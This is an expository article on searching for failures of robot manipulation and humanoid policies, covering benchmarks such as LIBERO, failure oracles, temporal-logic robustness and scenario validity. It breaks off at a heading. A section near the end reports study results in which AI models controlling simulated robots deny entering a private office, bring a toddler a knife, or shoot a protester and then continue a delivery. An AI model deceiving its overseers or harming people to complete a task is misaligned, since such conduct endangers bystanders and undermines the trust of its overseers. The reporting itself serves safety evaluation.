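# Searching for Failures of Robot Manipulation and Humanoid Policies

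## What a robot policy is and what it means to search for its failures

A robot policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns a robot's observations into actions. It takes in camera images, joint positions and often a written instruction, and outputs the next movements of the arm, hand or legs. Developers usually report a policy's quality as its success rate, the share of attempts at a fixed set of tasks that succeed. The best policies now score above 95% on the most widely used task sets, but they can fail when a bowl is in a different place, the camera is at a different angle or the instruction is reworded. In a search for such failures, a person or program chooses each test to try to make the robot fail, instead of repeating the standard tests and counting successes.

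### Policies for arms and policies for whole bodies

Manipulation policies move an arm and a gripper. Most learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task many times by remote control, and training adjusts the policy's neural network until its output matches what the person did in the same situation. One difficulty is that a task often has several good solutions. If half the demonstrators grasp a mug from the left and half from the right, a network that outputs the average will close the gripper in the middle. Diffusion policies avoid this by starting from random numbers and refining them over several steps into one definite sequence of movements.

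A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a manipulation policy built on a vision-language model, a large network already trained on images and text. OpenVLA, an open model, divides each dimension of the robot's motion into 256 intervals and produces an action as a string of tokens, as a chatbot produces words. π0, the first model in the pi family from the company Physical Intelligence, instead generates continuous movements. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) explains that π0 attaches a second network, the action expert, which generates these movements by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. Current VLAs mostly work in rounds. In each round, the model processes the newest images and outputs a chunk of 10 to 50 future actions. The robot carries out the whole chunk before the next round begins, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot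 Factories* (2026). If a cup slides during a chunk, the robot cannot react until the chunk ends.

Whole-body controllers move all the joints of a legged or humanoid robot while keeping its balance. Developers train them mainly in simulation by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. In *HuMiT* (2026), for example, the robot has to follow a reference motion. The reward adds up terms of the form $w_i \exp(-e_i/\delta_i^2)$, where $e_i$ is one tracking error (such as the error in a body part's position), $w_i$ is its weight and $\delta_i$ is a tolerance. Each term equals its full weight when the match is perfect and is close to zero when the error is large. The simulator also randomly varies pushes, friction, limb masses and motor strength during training, because a simulated robot never exactly matches the real one. Training therefore already includes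 many random pushes, and a tester will learn little from more of the same strength.

The two kinds of policy can work together. *HITCH* (2026) mentions SONIC, a single whole-body controller that takes commands from a human operator, a motion planner or a VLA. A fall in such a system may start with a bad command or with the controller's bad response to a good one.

General language models now also control robots directly. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) presents the first version of AA-Robotics-Sim, a benchmark in which a language model works as a coding agent to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, the model gets five practice attempts and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and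 layouts. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 61 successes in 100 attempts and a score of 71.0 out of 100, which includes some credit for partial progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second, with 43 successes and a score of 57.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's score averages very different results across tasks. It was perfect on the toy piano, the abacus and the conveyor, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

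### What a success rate measures

A rollout is one attempt at a task by a policy, in simulation or on hardware. Most rollouts in this field run in a simulator, a program that computes step by step how bodies move and collide and what the robot's cameras would show. Simulated rollouts require few resources and can't injure anyone, and a tester can repeat one with a single thing changed. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for success, and a policy's success rate on it is the fraction of its rollouts that succeed.

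The standard example is *LIBERO*, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots learn one task after another, but which has since become a general test for VLAs. It contains 130 tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer, with 50 human demonstrations for each. A task is defined by a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, which determines where the objects may be placed, and a goal, which is a logical condition such as On(bowl, plate) that the simulator can check. The usual test takes four suites of ten tasks and runs each task from 50 fixed starting states, for 500 rollouts per suite. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best open models score 93 to 98% on this test.

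Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) object in *RoboLab* that LIBERO often uses nearly identical environments for training and testing, so a policy trained on the demonstrations hardly needs to generalise. On their own 120 simulated tasks, they tested policies whose robot training data came entirely from the real world. The best of these, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0% of rollouts. This result is not directly comparable with the LIBERO score because the tasks and training both differ, but a reader who knew only the LIBERO score would not have predicted it.

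The simplest problem with an average success rate is that it covers only the scenes tested. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varies the LIBERO tasks by changing the object layout, the camera, the arm's starting pose, the instruction, the light, the background or the sensor noise. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 79.6% under changed light, to 15.8% with a moved camera and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Newer policies can do much better, but a gap remains. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy named ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and, without further training, 80.03% over 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. In the Object suite, ABot-M0 succeeded in all 500 standard rollouts but failed in 418 of the 2,518 varied ones.

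An average also does not show how the failures are spread. A robot that scores 95% could fail one time in twenty in every scene, or it could always fail in one scene out of twenty, which matters a good deal to an owner whose kitchen is that scene. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that two policies, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, both scored 95.00% on clean scenes, but over 22 kinds of perturbation GR00T-N1.7 kept 57.38% and AVA-VLA 49.67%. One cause was distracting text added to the instructions. With even the mildest such text, AVA-VLA kept 1.6% of its clean success rate, while GR00T-N1.7 and four other policies kept roughly 60 to 73%.

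A policy can even score well on a benchmark without the skill that the benchmark seems to test. Fei and colleagues gave a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, and its success on the Object suite hardly changed. When they asked policies to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup, the arm still tended to go for the soup. The standard test doesn't reveal this problem because the scene alone is enough to identify the task.

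Even if a policy faces the same mix of scenes at home as on the benchmark, one that passes all 500 rollouts may still fail often at home. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of passing all 500, because $0.994^{500} \approx 0.05$. At a hundred jobs a day, it would fail more than once every two days on average.

Testing more scenes helps, but a list drawn up in advance can cover only a small fraction of the possible settings. Cui and colleagues varied eleven properties of the robot's set-up, such as camera position and control rate, one at a time at five levels each, and ran 881,500 rollouts on nine policies. Trying every combination, with five altered levels and one normal level per property, would take $6^{11}$ settings, or about 360 million, for a single task. A search uses the outcomes of earlier rollouts to decide which of those settings to try next.

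### Scenarios and failures in symbols

The methods for such searches come largely from aerospace and driving. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) looked for the most likely near mid-air collisions under a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews the algorithms that engineers use on aircraft and autonomous vehicles.

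Their notation needs little change for robots. A scenario is everything the tester fixes or samples for one rollout: the scene, the instruction, the physical properties and any disturbances. A vector of scenario parameters, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, describes it. For a kitchen arm, $x_1$ and $x_2$ might be the position of a mug on the counter, $x_3$ the brightness of the lamp, $x_4$ the friction of the mug's glaze and $x_5$ the wording of the instruction. For a walking robot, the vector might hold the force of a push at every time step, in which case $n$ is in the hundreds. The set $X$ contains all the scenarios the tester allows.

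Running the policy in scenario $x$ produces a trajectory $\tau = f(x)$, the sequence of states that the robot and its surroundings pass through. Formally, a failure is a set $F$ of trajectories, for example all those in which the mug hits the floor or is not on the rack after sixty seconds. The rollout fails when $f(x) \in F$, and the failure oracle is the rule, program or judge that decides whether it does.

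A diffusion policy begins each chunk from random numbers, so it can succeed in a scene once and fail in the same scene the next time. The tester can either include the random seed in $x$, so that $f(x)$ has a single value again, or ask how often the policy fails at $x$ instead of whether it fails. $f$ is also a black box. Anyone with the simulator can compute $f(x)$ for a chosen $x$, but Corso and colleagues note that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for techniques that prove a property outright. A search that finds no failures therefore doesn't prove that the policy has none, although it may raise confidence in the policy.

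### Three goals

"Find the failures" can mean at least three different things. Falsification asks for any one scenario in which the policy violates its specification:

$$\text{find } x \in X \text{ such that } f(x) \in F.$$

Another goal is to find the failures most worth knowing about. Often this means finding the most likely failure, the $x$ that maximises $p(x)$ among all $x$ with $f(x) \in F$. The nominal distribution $p$ gives the probability of each scenario in the robot's ordinary use. Lee and colleagues argue that likelihood matters because in many domains some failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment. A tester can instead look for the most varied failures using quality-diversity search, which collects many different strong solutions, while ordinary optimisation keeps only the best one.

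Lastly, one can estimate the failure probability, the chance that a rollout drawn from the nominal distribution fails:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \in F\}\big].$$

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A robot arm has the task "put the mug on the drying rack". Its policy always fails in three kinds of scene, which never occur together, and succeeds in all others. The same policy is used in a family kitchen and in an office canteen that is open only during the day and has identical mugs.

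| Scene in which the policy fails | Family kitchen | Office canteen |
|---|---|---|
| Evening lamp on, handle turned to the wall | 1 in 100 | never |
| A second mug of the same colour on the counter | 1 in 250 | 9 in 10 |
| Mug inside a colander, camera knocked askew | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

Falsification may return the colander scene, which is a correct answer in both kitchens because the policy fails on it. A search for varied failures should return all three scenes in both kitchens, a list that would help an engineer make repairs. The most likely failure is the evening lamp in the family kitchen and the second mug in the canteen. The failure probability is about 1.4% for the family, or one failure a week at ten mugs a day, and about 90% for the canteen, where the robot is useless. Repairing only the colander case would fix a real failure but would not noticeably change either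 probability.

Falsification therefore needs only the set $X$, and the search for varied failures also needs some measure of how much two failures differ. Neither needs the nominal distribution. To identify the most likely failure, the tester must know which scenes are more common than others, but not how common each one is. Knowing the most likely failure can still mislead the tester, because a hundred slightly different ways of dropping the mug, each rare, may together cause more breakages than the most likely single one.

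Estimating the failure probability requires the actual values of $p(x)$. Importance sampling can save rollouts by drawing scenarios from a distribution $q$ in which failures are common and weighting each result by $p(x)/q(x)$, but an error in $p$ still carries over into the estimate. If the awkward evening scene made up 3 in 100 occasions in the family kitchen instead of the assumed 1 in 100, the true failure probability would be 3.4%, and running more rollouts under the wrong $p$ would not reveal the error.

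A LIBERO success rate is also an estimate of this last kind. It is one minus a failure probability, with the benchmark's starting states in place of $p$. Liu and colleagues generated those states to fit the instructions, without measuring how often bowls stand in each place in people's kitchens. According to Corso and colleagues, a real $p$ can come from expert knowledge or recorded data, but nobody yet has enough of either for ordinary homes and factories.

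## Deciding whether the robot failed

The failure oracle, which decides whether a rollout failed, can be very simple. For a walking robot, it may check only whether the body hit the ground, and for a car, whether it collided. Manipulation is harder to judge because an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" leaves out most of what the owner wants, including that nothing else gets broken. Oracle errors also misdirect the search, causing it to collect scenes where the robot succeeded or miss scenes where it failed.

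### Conditions on the final state

Most manipulation benchmarks, like LIBERO, use hand-written conditions on the final state to determine success. The simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a short program can check these conditions without cameras.

Suppose the arm knocks a vase to the floor and breaks it while moving the cup to the shelf. The rollout still counts as a success because On(cup, shelf) is true at the end. An engineer can add a condition that the vase must still be standing, but that condition doesn't cover the laptop or wine glass that may be in the next scene.

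*MANGO* (Valle, Ali et al., 2026) describes a case from a simulated humanoid benchmark in which the robot had to store a bottle in a cabinet and close the door. The robot left the bottle outside, in the path of the door, and the closing door pushed it in. The benchmark's success condition held at the end, so the rollout passed.

The conditions can also give the wrong result for the very thing they check. Valle and colleagues found that LIBERO's function for "the object is lifted" compared the object's height with a threshold measured from the ground. In some scenes the table top was higher than the threshold, so the function counted untouched objects as lifted.

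### Rules about the whole attempt

To detect the failure with the vase, an oracle has to examine the whole rollout, not just its last moment. Signal temporal logic is a language for writing rules for such checks, based on measurements that change over time. Its main operators are always ($\square\,\varphi$), which requires $\varphi$ to hold at every moment; eventually ($\Diamond\,\varphi$), which requires $\varphi$ to hold at some moment; and until ($\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$), which requires $\varphi$ to hold up to a moment at which $\psi$ becomes true. For example, "keep a firm grip until the cup stands on the shelf" is an until rule.

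Take the requirement "eventually the cup is on the shelf, and the gripper force always stays under 20 N". Let $d$ be how far the cup is inside the edge of the shelf in centimetres, with negative values while it is still outside, and let $F$ be the gripper force in newtons. The rule is then

$$\varphi = \Diamond(d > 0) \wedge \square(F < 20).$$

Signal temporal logic gives a robustness score $\rho$ as well as a verdict. The score measures by how much a rollout satisfied or violated the rule. For a basic statement, the score is the margin by which it holds or fails. For "always", it is the smallest margin over time, because a single violation breaks the rule. For "eventually", it is the largest margin, since the condition only has to hold once. For "and", it is the smaller of the two parts' scores. For $\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi$, each moment has a value, which is the smaller of $\psi$'s margin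 at that moment and $\varphi$'s smallest margin before it. The score is the largest of these values.

Centimetres and newtons are not comparable, so the tester must first scale the margins. Here, 10 cm and 20 N each count as one unit:

$$\rho(\varphi) = \min\left(\max_t \frac{d(t)}{10},\ \min_t \frac{20 - F(t)}{20}\right).$$

An invented rollout with five measurements shows the calculation:

| Time (s) | $d$ (cm) | $F$ (N) | $d/10$ | $(20-F)/20$ |
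|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | 0 | −4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −25 | 12 | −2.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −10 | 17 | −1.0 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The largest value in the distance column is 0.5 and the smallest in the force column is 0.1, so the robustness is 0.1. The score is positive, so the robot satisfied the rule, but the force came close to violating it.

Suppose the tester varies the weight of the cup. With a light cup, the force peaks at 12 N and the robustness is 0.4. With the cup in the table, the robustness is 0.1, and with a heavy cup whose force peaks at 23 N, it is −0.15. A pass-or-fail oracle would return pass, pass, fail, so the first two rollouts would give no basis for trying heavier cups. The graded score falls from 0.4 to 0.1 over those two rollouts, so a search using it can move towards heavier cups before anything has failed. This matters most when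 failures are rare, because a pass-or-fail search may run thousands of rollouts that all pass.

The score depends on the scaling. If 100 cm counted as one unit of distance, the same rollout would score 0.05 and distance would be the smallest margin, so the search would look for badly placed cups instead of hard grips. Because the score is a minimum, it also leaves out every other margin. The formula $\Diamond(d>0)$ is true even if the cup falls off the shelf a second later. A tester who wants the cup to stay there has to write $\Diamond\square(d>0)$, which means that from some moment on the cup is always on the shelf.

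### How often robots break such rules

In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) wrote temporal rules for manipulation and checked seven policies against them. Their logic, linear temporal logic over finite traces, has the same three operators, but its basic statements are only true or false, so it gives no robustness score. Ten rule templates cover eight kinds of hazard. For example, the robot must never make unsafe contact, every object it releases must come to rest, and after touching raw food it must not touch anything clean until it has been sanitised. For the vase problem, the checking program scans every pair of touching bodies in the scene, including objects unrelated to the task. The other rules refer to properties such as "raw" or "fragile" instead of named objects. These properties come from a database of 262 kinds of object and fixture, so nobody has to write a new rule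 for each kitchen item.

Even simple rules had to be revised before they worked. Taken literally, "once the robot grasps an object, the grasp stays stable until release" marks a rollout as unsafe if it ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly, because no release ever comes. It can also pass a robot that lets an object slip, because the sensor signals for a slip look like those for a release. Huang and colleagues therefore split the rule into one that accepts rollouts ending with the object still held and one that requires every drop to be a proper release. Such revisions turned the ten templates into 20 working rules.

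π0, π0.5, RLDX-1 and two versions of GR00T ran on both LIBERO and the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa365, while OpenVLA and Cosmos Policy ran only on LIBERO. The tests used 40 LIBERO tasks and 50 RoboCasa365 tasks, with 50 rollouts per policy on each task. Depending on the policy, between 29% and 42% of rollouts broke at least one rule on RoboCasa365, and between 3% and 27% did on LIBERO. On RoboCasa365, the share rose with task length, from 12% for single-step tasks to 60% for the longest ones.

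Some of those rollouts had reached their goal, so an oracle that checked only the final state would have passed them. Huang and colleagues count violations per triggered event, an occasion on which a rule applies, such as the start of a grasp. Successful rollouts had between 7 and 41 violations per thousand events, depending on policy and benchmark, and the rate in failed rollouts was 1.7 to 7 times as high. A kitchen rollout contained 8 to 19 events for the contact rule alone, so violations were more common per rollout than per event. In plating and serving tasks, successful rollouts were less safe than the average, with about 100 violations per thousand events against about 60 overall.

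A higher success rate also does not necessarily make movement safer. Huang and colleagues compared three training recipes for GR00T N1.5. Success rates ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, but the violation rate stayed between 49 and 55 per thousand occasions.

All these figures depend on the checking program being right. A person reviewed all 81 violations that it reported in recordings of human operators, plus 19 cases in which it reported none, and agreed with all 100 verdicts. This is good evidence that the program raises few false alarms, at least on recordings of people, but much weaker evidence that it misses few violations. If 15% of its "no violation" verdicts were wrong, it would still pass a check of 19 about one time in twenty. The program also tolerates forbidden contact for up to 20 frames, or one second, so it may miss a quick knock that topples a vase.

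### Oracles that language models write

Valle and colleagues use language models to write an oracle from the instruction, whereas engineers wrote the rules above by hand. Their system, MANGO, breaks "store the bottle of water in the fridge" into opening the fridge and picking up the bottle, in either order, then placing the bottle inside, then closing the door. It builds a check for each step from the simulator's existing functions. One model proposes the steps and checks, several others criticise them, and another accepts the result or sends it back with corrections.

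The criticism makes oracles much more likely to run. On ten LIBERO tasks, 79% of MANGO's oracles ran without error, and on 24 tasks for a simulated humanoid, 93% did. When a single model wrote everything in one pass, the figures were 11% and 1%. But an oracle can run and still check the wrong thing. When the stage that lists the basic steps was removed, the share of LIBERO oracles that ran without error rose from 80% to 99%, but most of them left out intermediate steps and mainly checked the final state, which is easier to program.

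MANGO's oracles agreed with the benchmarks' hand-written oracles on 91% of 2,814 rollouts. Either oracle could be wrong, so Valle and colleagues inspected all 263 disagreements. At least 85 were MANGO's errors, caused by incorrect arguments to a function. In others, the hand-written oracle was wrong, as with the bottle that the door pushed into the cabinet, which MANGO correctly reported as a failure. The number of these is unclear, because the text gives 48 across three tasks but the results for those tasks add up to only 25.

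Another 48 disagreements came from one task, in which an object landed in a container and sometimes bounced out again. MANGO's oracle passed these rollouts because the placement condition had held for a moment, while the hand-written oracle failed them. Valle and colleagues blame unrealistic physics in the simulator and side with MANGO. That seems too lenient, since an owner who found the container empty would not think the robot had done its job. The instruction doesn't specify whether the object must be in the container at some point ($\Diamond\,\text{In}$ in temporal logic) or must eventually stay there ($\Diamond\square\,\text{In}$).

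To compare MANGO's oracles with people, reviewers watched videos of 336 failed rollouts and noted the first step that failed. The oracles identified the same step in 78% of the rollouts, including all 96 on LIBERO but only 70% of the 240 with the humanoid. Overall agreement was 50% before the repair of two faulty simulator functions, including the one for lifted objects. Knowing which step failed helps an engineer decide what to fix more than a bare "failed" does, but with the humanoid the identified step would have been wrong about 30% of the time.

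### Language models as judges

A model can also decide directly whether the robot succeeded. *SceneSmith* (Pfaff, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) does this in a system that generates furnished rooms from written descriptions. Because the rooms are new, nobody has written success conditions for them, so an evaluator agent decides whether the robot completed its task. The agent uses images and the scene's symbolic state, which is the simulator's record of the objects and where they are.

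Images and the symbolic state each help with failures that the other can miss. It is hard to tell from an image whether a cup rests on the shelf or hangs a few millimetres above it in the gripper, but the symbolic state shows this. Images can show a tablecloth dragged halfway off the table, which the state may not record. On a real robot, exact object positions are usually missing, and a vision-language judge gets only the instruction and some video frames. It can miss anything that the arm hides from the camera or that happens between two frames, and it has no direct measure of force.

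People can check such a judge by labelling a sample of rollouts, but the overall percentage of agreement is a poor summary. If 1% of rollouts fail, a judge that labels every rollout a success will agree with people 99% of the time without finding a single failure. The tester needs both the detection rate, the share of real failures that the judge reports, and the false-alarm rate, the share of successful rollouts that it reports as failures.

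### Comparing two rollouts

Sometimes it is easier to say how two rollouts should relate than to say what a correct one looks like. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how a robot's behaviour should change, or stay the same, when the tester changes the scenario in a known way. For example, the robot should move in much the same way whether it is told to "put the cup on the shelf" or "place the cup on the shelf", and adding a book at the far end of the table should make little difference. The tester runs the original and changed scenarios, compares the gripper's paths, and reports a violation if the paths differ by more than a set distance. This requires no definition of success, and it also works outside simulation because a real arm records its own joint positions.

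Relations can also require the robot's behavior to change. If the instruction names another object, the arm should go somewhere else, and if the instruction is empty, the robot should perform worse than with the original. Fei and colleagues used these checks to find that OpenVLA-OFT was ignoring its instructions.

The method cannot catch a policy that drops the cup in both versions. It also raises false alarms, because a policy that starts from random numbers may choose a different but equally good grasp in each rollout. Comparing outcomes instead of paths helps only partly. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time in both versions, independently, exactly one rollout will succeed in $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$ of pairs, even though the change made no difference. A tester should therefore first repeat the original scene several times to learn how much the policy varies on its own.

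### False alarms when failures are rare

False alarms cause the most trouble when the policy rarely fails. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of rollouts, and an oracle detects 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of successful rollouts. In 10,000 rollouts, the oracle reports 90 of the 100 failures. It also reports 495 of the 9,900 successes, so about 15% of its 585 reports are real failures.

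MANGO's results show how much the share of failure reports that are correct depends on the policy's failure rate. Valle and colleagues deliberately chose a sample in which about 63% of rollouts were failures, and 91% of MANGO's failure reports matched the hand-written oracles. Taking those oracles as the truth, MANGO detected 94.5% of failures and raised a false alarm on 15.8% of good rollouts. If those two rates held for a policy that fails 1% of the time, only about 6% of MANGO's failure reports would be correct. This estimate is somewhat too low because some of the "false" alarms were correct, but even with half the false-alarm rate, about nine in ten reports would be wrong.

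How much harm this does depends on the tester's goal. In falsification, one real failure is enough, and a person can watch the videos and discard the false reports. Watching 585 one-minute videos takes about ten hours. A second oracle with the same error rates would raise the share of real reports from 15% to about 77%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first oracle's. Running the same oracle twice on the same video would probably repeat most of its mistakes.

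For an estimate of the failure probability, false alarms are more serious. The oracle in the example reports failure in 5.85% of rollouts, nearly six times the true rate. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{0.0585 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.01.$$

However, the correction is very sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If the tester assumed 5% but the true rate were 5.5%, the corrected estimate would be about 1.6% instead of 1%.

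A search can raise or lower the share of reported failures that are real. If it finds a region where 30% of rollouts really fail and the oracle's error rates stay the same, 89% of the reports there will be real. But a search for rollouts that the oracle reports as failures will also find scenes that the oracle misjudges, such as a glossy shelf on which the cup's reflection looks like a second cup. The false-alarm rate there may be far above the 5% measured on ordinary scenes. The sample that people check should therefore come from the rollouts that the search produced.

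### Failures of judgement and honesty

When a general language model controls a robot, the robot can move correctly but act on a wrong decision. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, work done under Anthropic's Fellows Program. They tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios. For each scenario, the models both answered a written description in text and controlled a simulated robot in the same situation.

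The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in text, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings and did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the experiments to bring out failures, and they warn that the rates do not reflect how often such failures would happen in real use. Choosing scenarios for this purpose may also have widened the gap between the text and robot versions. The results still show that a model can pass a written test about a situation and then fail in the robot version of it.

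The two failures need very different oracles. A condition on the simulator's state, such as no blade coming within a metre of a child, could detect the knife failure if someone thought to specify it beforehand. In the office case, the robot's path shows that the denial was false, but not whether the model was lying or had lost track of where it was. That depends on what the model believed, and the evidence has to come from what it wrote, which cameras and force sensors don't record.

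Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, report a case in which a task-success oracle would be misleading, because it could count a run as a success even though the robot shot someone. They told models to deliver a package with a simulated robot that had a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, and then continued the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. Nearly everyone would call shooting the protester a failure, but some people might defend shooting the attacker. A tester therefore has to decide what a robot may do to protect someone before any oracle can count the failures.

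## Which test scenes are fair

A search can always make a robot fail by making its task impossible. If the tester lets the search move the mug anywhere, it will eventually put the mug out of the arm's reach. The oracle will then correctly report a failure that no policy could have avoided.

The published benchmark *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) included scenes that no policy could complete. It moved the object that the robot had to pick up by up to 35 cm. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) checked the benchmark's files and found that the largest shift along one axis of the table put the object out of reach in five of the ten tasks. With the largest shift along the other axis, the basket was off the table in four tasks and a fifth task would not load. Half the rollouts were therefore impossible along either axis. With the largest shift along the first axis, *RageVLA*'s own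 policy succeeded in 44.5% of all rollouts but in 83.0% of the possible ones. π0.5 failed in all the possible rollouts too, so the impossible scenes do not explain its score of zero.

Three conditions help to sort such cases. A scene is valid if it still poses the stated task, which means that the instruction fits the scene and the oracle checks what the instruction asks for. It is feasible if some competent controller, with the same body and sensors, could succeed. It is plausible if it could occur in the robot's ordinary use. The last two have simple formulas, where $c$ ranges over all such controllers and the tester chooses the thresholds $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

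$$\text{feasible: } \max_{c} P(\text{success} \mid x, c) \ge \alpha, \qquad \text{plausible: } p(x) \ge \beta.$$

Validity has no such formula because it depends on what the words mean.

### Four hard cases

| Scene | Valid? | Feasible? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the bowl next to the plate", with the bowl 40 cm away | Doubtful | Yes, if within reach | Yes |
| Dark room | Yes | Not with ordinary cameras alone | Yes |
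| Transparent cup | Yes | Depends on the sensors | Yes |
| Mirror behind the table | Yes | Yes, if the arm has room | Yes |

If the room contains only one bowl, most people would fetch it even though the instruction describes it wrongly. But if a second bowl is now beside the plate, the instruction refers to that bowl. A robot that picks up the second bowl is right, but an oracle written for the first will report a failure.

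A dark room is a valid and very common test scene. When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the external camera and kept the wrist camera, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67% of rollouts, but real darkness would black out both. A tester who removes the scene as infeasible won't learn whether the robot stops or sweeps its arm across the counter. It seems better to keep the scene and change the oracle so that stopping or asking for light counts as success.

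Whether the transparent cup is a fair test depends on who has to be able to grasp it. A controller that reads the cup's exact position from the simulator can grasp it easily, but this proves only that the arm can reach it. A person can grasp it by sight, but human eyes differ from the robot's cameras. The mirror raises a different problem because it is a physical obstacle as well as a source of reflections.

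### Enforcing the conditions

The easiest method is to limit the range of each scene parameter. Fei and colleagues, for instance, move the external camera back to at most twice its original distance. But limits on single parameters handle relations between objects badly. When Singh and Kanjilal generated training scenes, they moved objects only slightly in tasks with phrases like "next to the plate", so that the instruction stayed true. This also excludes valid scenes in which the bowl and the plate move 40 cm together.

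Constraint repair changes a faulty scene until it meets the rules. In the RoboLab system of Yang and colleagues, a language model proposes a scene and a geometric solver computes the objects' positions. A simulator then lets the objects settle for 300 steps. If any object moves more than about 2 cm, the model gets an error message and revises the scene. If the task is to put one object inside another, a program also checks that it fits. The stability rule rejects scenes with an apple hovering in the air, but it also rejects scenes where a ladle slides a little way down the rim of a pan before it comes to rest. Such arrangements are common in real kitchens.

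A reference controller gives the best evidence of feasibility, because a single success proves that the task is possible in the simulator. Singh and Kanjilal adapted human demonstrations to each new scene, replayed them and kept only the scenes where the replay succeeded. But a reference controller can also fail at a feasible task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to LIBERO-PRO, tested 17 policies under one lasting change to how the robot executes its actions. Fifteen of them succeeded in at most 5% of rollouts, while X-VLA and LingBot-VA reached 71.7% and 86.7%. A tester using any of the 15 as the reference would probably have rejected a feasible test.

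Using the tested policy itself as the reference is worse. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches for places to put a hazardous object so that the robot does something unsafe with it. Its formula requires the tested policy to still complete its task, which would exclude every scene where the policy fails. The paper doesn't apply this requirement strictly, since success fell to nearly zero for all six policies in some of its scenarios. It argues that the task stays feasible because only the added object moves. That is likely for a small object, but a controller that completes the task would prove it.

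People can also review the scenes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* used six rounds of human review to check 1,648 changed tasks, covering 19,776 rollouts and more than 82 hours of video. Reviewers can spot a basket in mid-air more easily than they can judge from a video whether a gripper could have reached behind a box. They may also reject a scene merely because it looks odd.

Language models are cheaper but sometimes change an instruction's meaning when they paraphrase it. Singh and Kanjilal had one write 20 paraphrases of each LIBERO instruction, and some paraphrases changed the meaning for six of the 130 tasks. In LIBERO-Plus, a model rewrote "push the plate to the front of the stove" as an order to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards an "area designated for cooking heat adjustment". A robot's owner would be unlikely to talk like this, and the second phrase does not clearly mean the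 front of the stove.

Even when a scene passes every check, the program that runs the test can make it invalid. In some LIBERO-PRO tests the goal changes, but Singh and Kanjilal found that the usual programs give the policy the old instruction and then check the new goal. The public leaderboard lists π0.5 at 1% on these tests, while an independent rerun with the correct instructions gave 26%. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which instructions the leaderboard entries had used. LIBERO-Plus has a similar problem. *MiniWAM* (2026) reports that the benchmark's raw instructions contain pieces of file names that describe the changed camera or texture, and that testers have to remove these pieces.

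### Whether implausible scenes are worth testing

The main argument against testing strange scenes is that they far outnumber ordinary ones, so a search without a plausibility limit will spend most of its rollouts on them. Engineers then have to decide whether to repair failures that a customer is unlikely ever to see. The mug inside a colander from the earlier example occurs once in a million jobs, so a family whose robot handles ten mugs a day would encounter it about once every 270 years.

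However, a manufacturer with 100,000 such robots would see that failure about once a day. This matters if the failure is a spilled pan of hot oil, but hardly at all if it is a dropped mug. Testers are also poor judges of what is plausible in other people's homes, where nobody has measured $p$.

Some impossible scenes also help diagnose policies. Zhou and colleagues removed the target object, and the policy still reached for where the object usually was and closed the gripper on air. Singh and Kanjilal gave their policy a false list of object positions while leaving the camera images correct. Success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, which is good evidence that the policy acts on the positions it receives instead of replaying a memorised movement.

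Implausible scenes seem worth testing but should not count towards a success rate. When one causes a failure, the tester can make the scene more ordinary step by step. The failure is worth fixing if it persists, but it can usually wait if it disappears at the first step.

### Accidents and attacks

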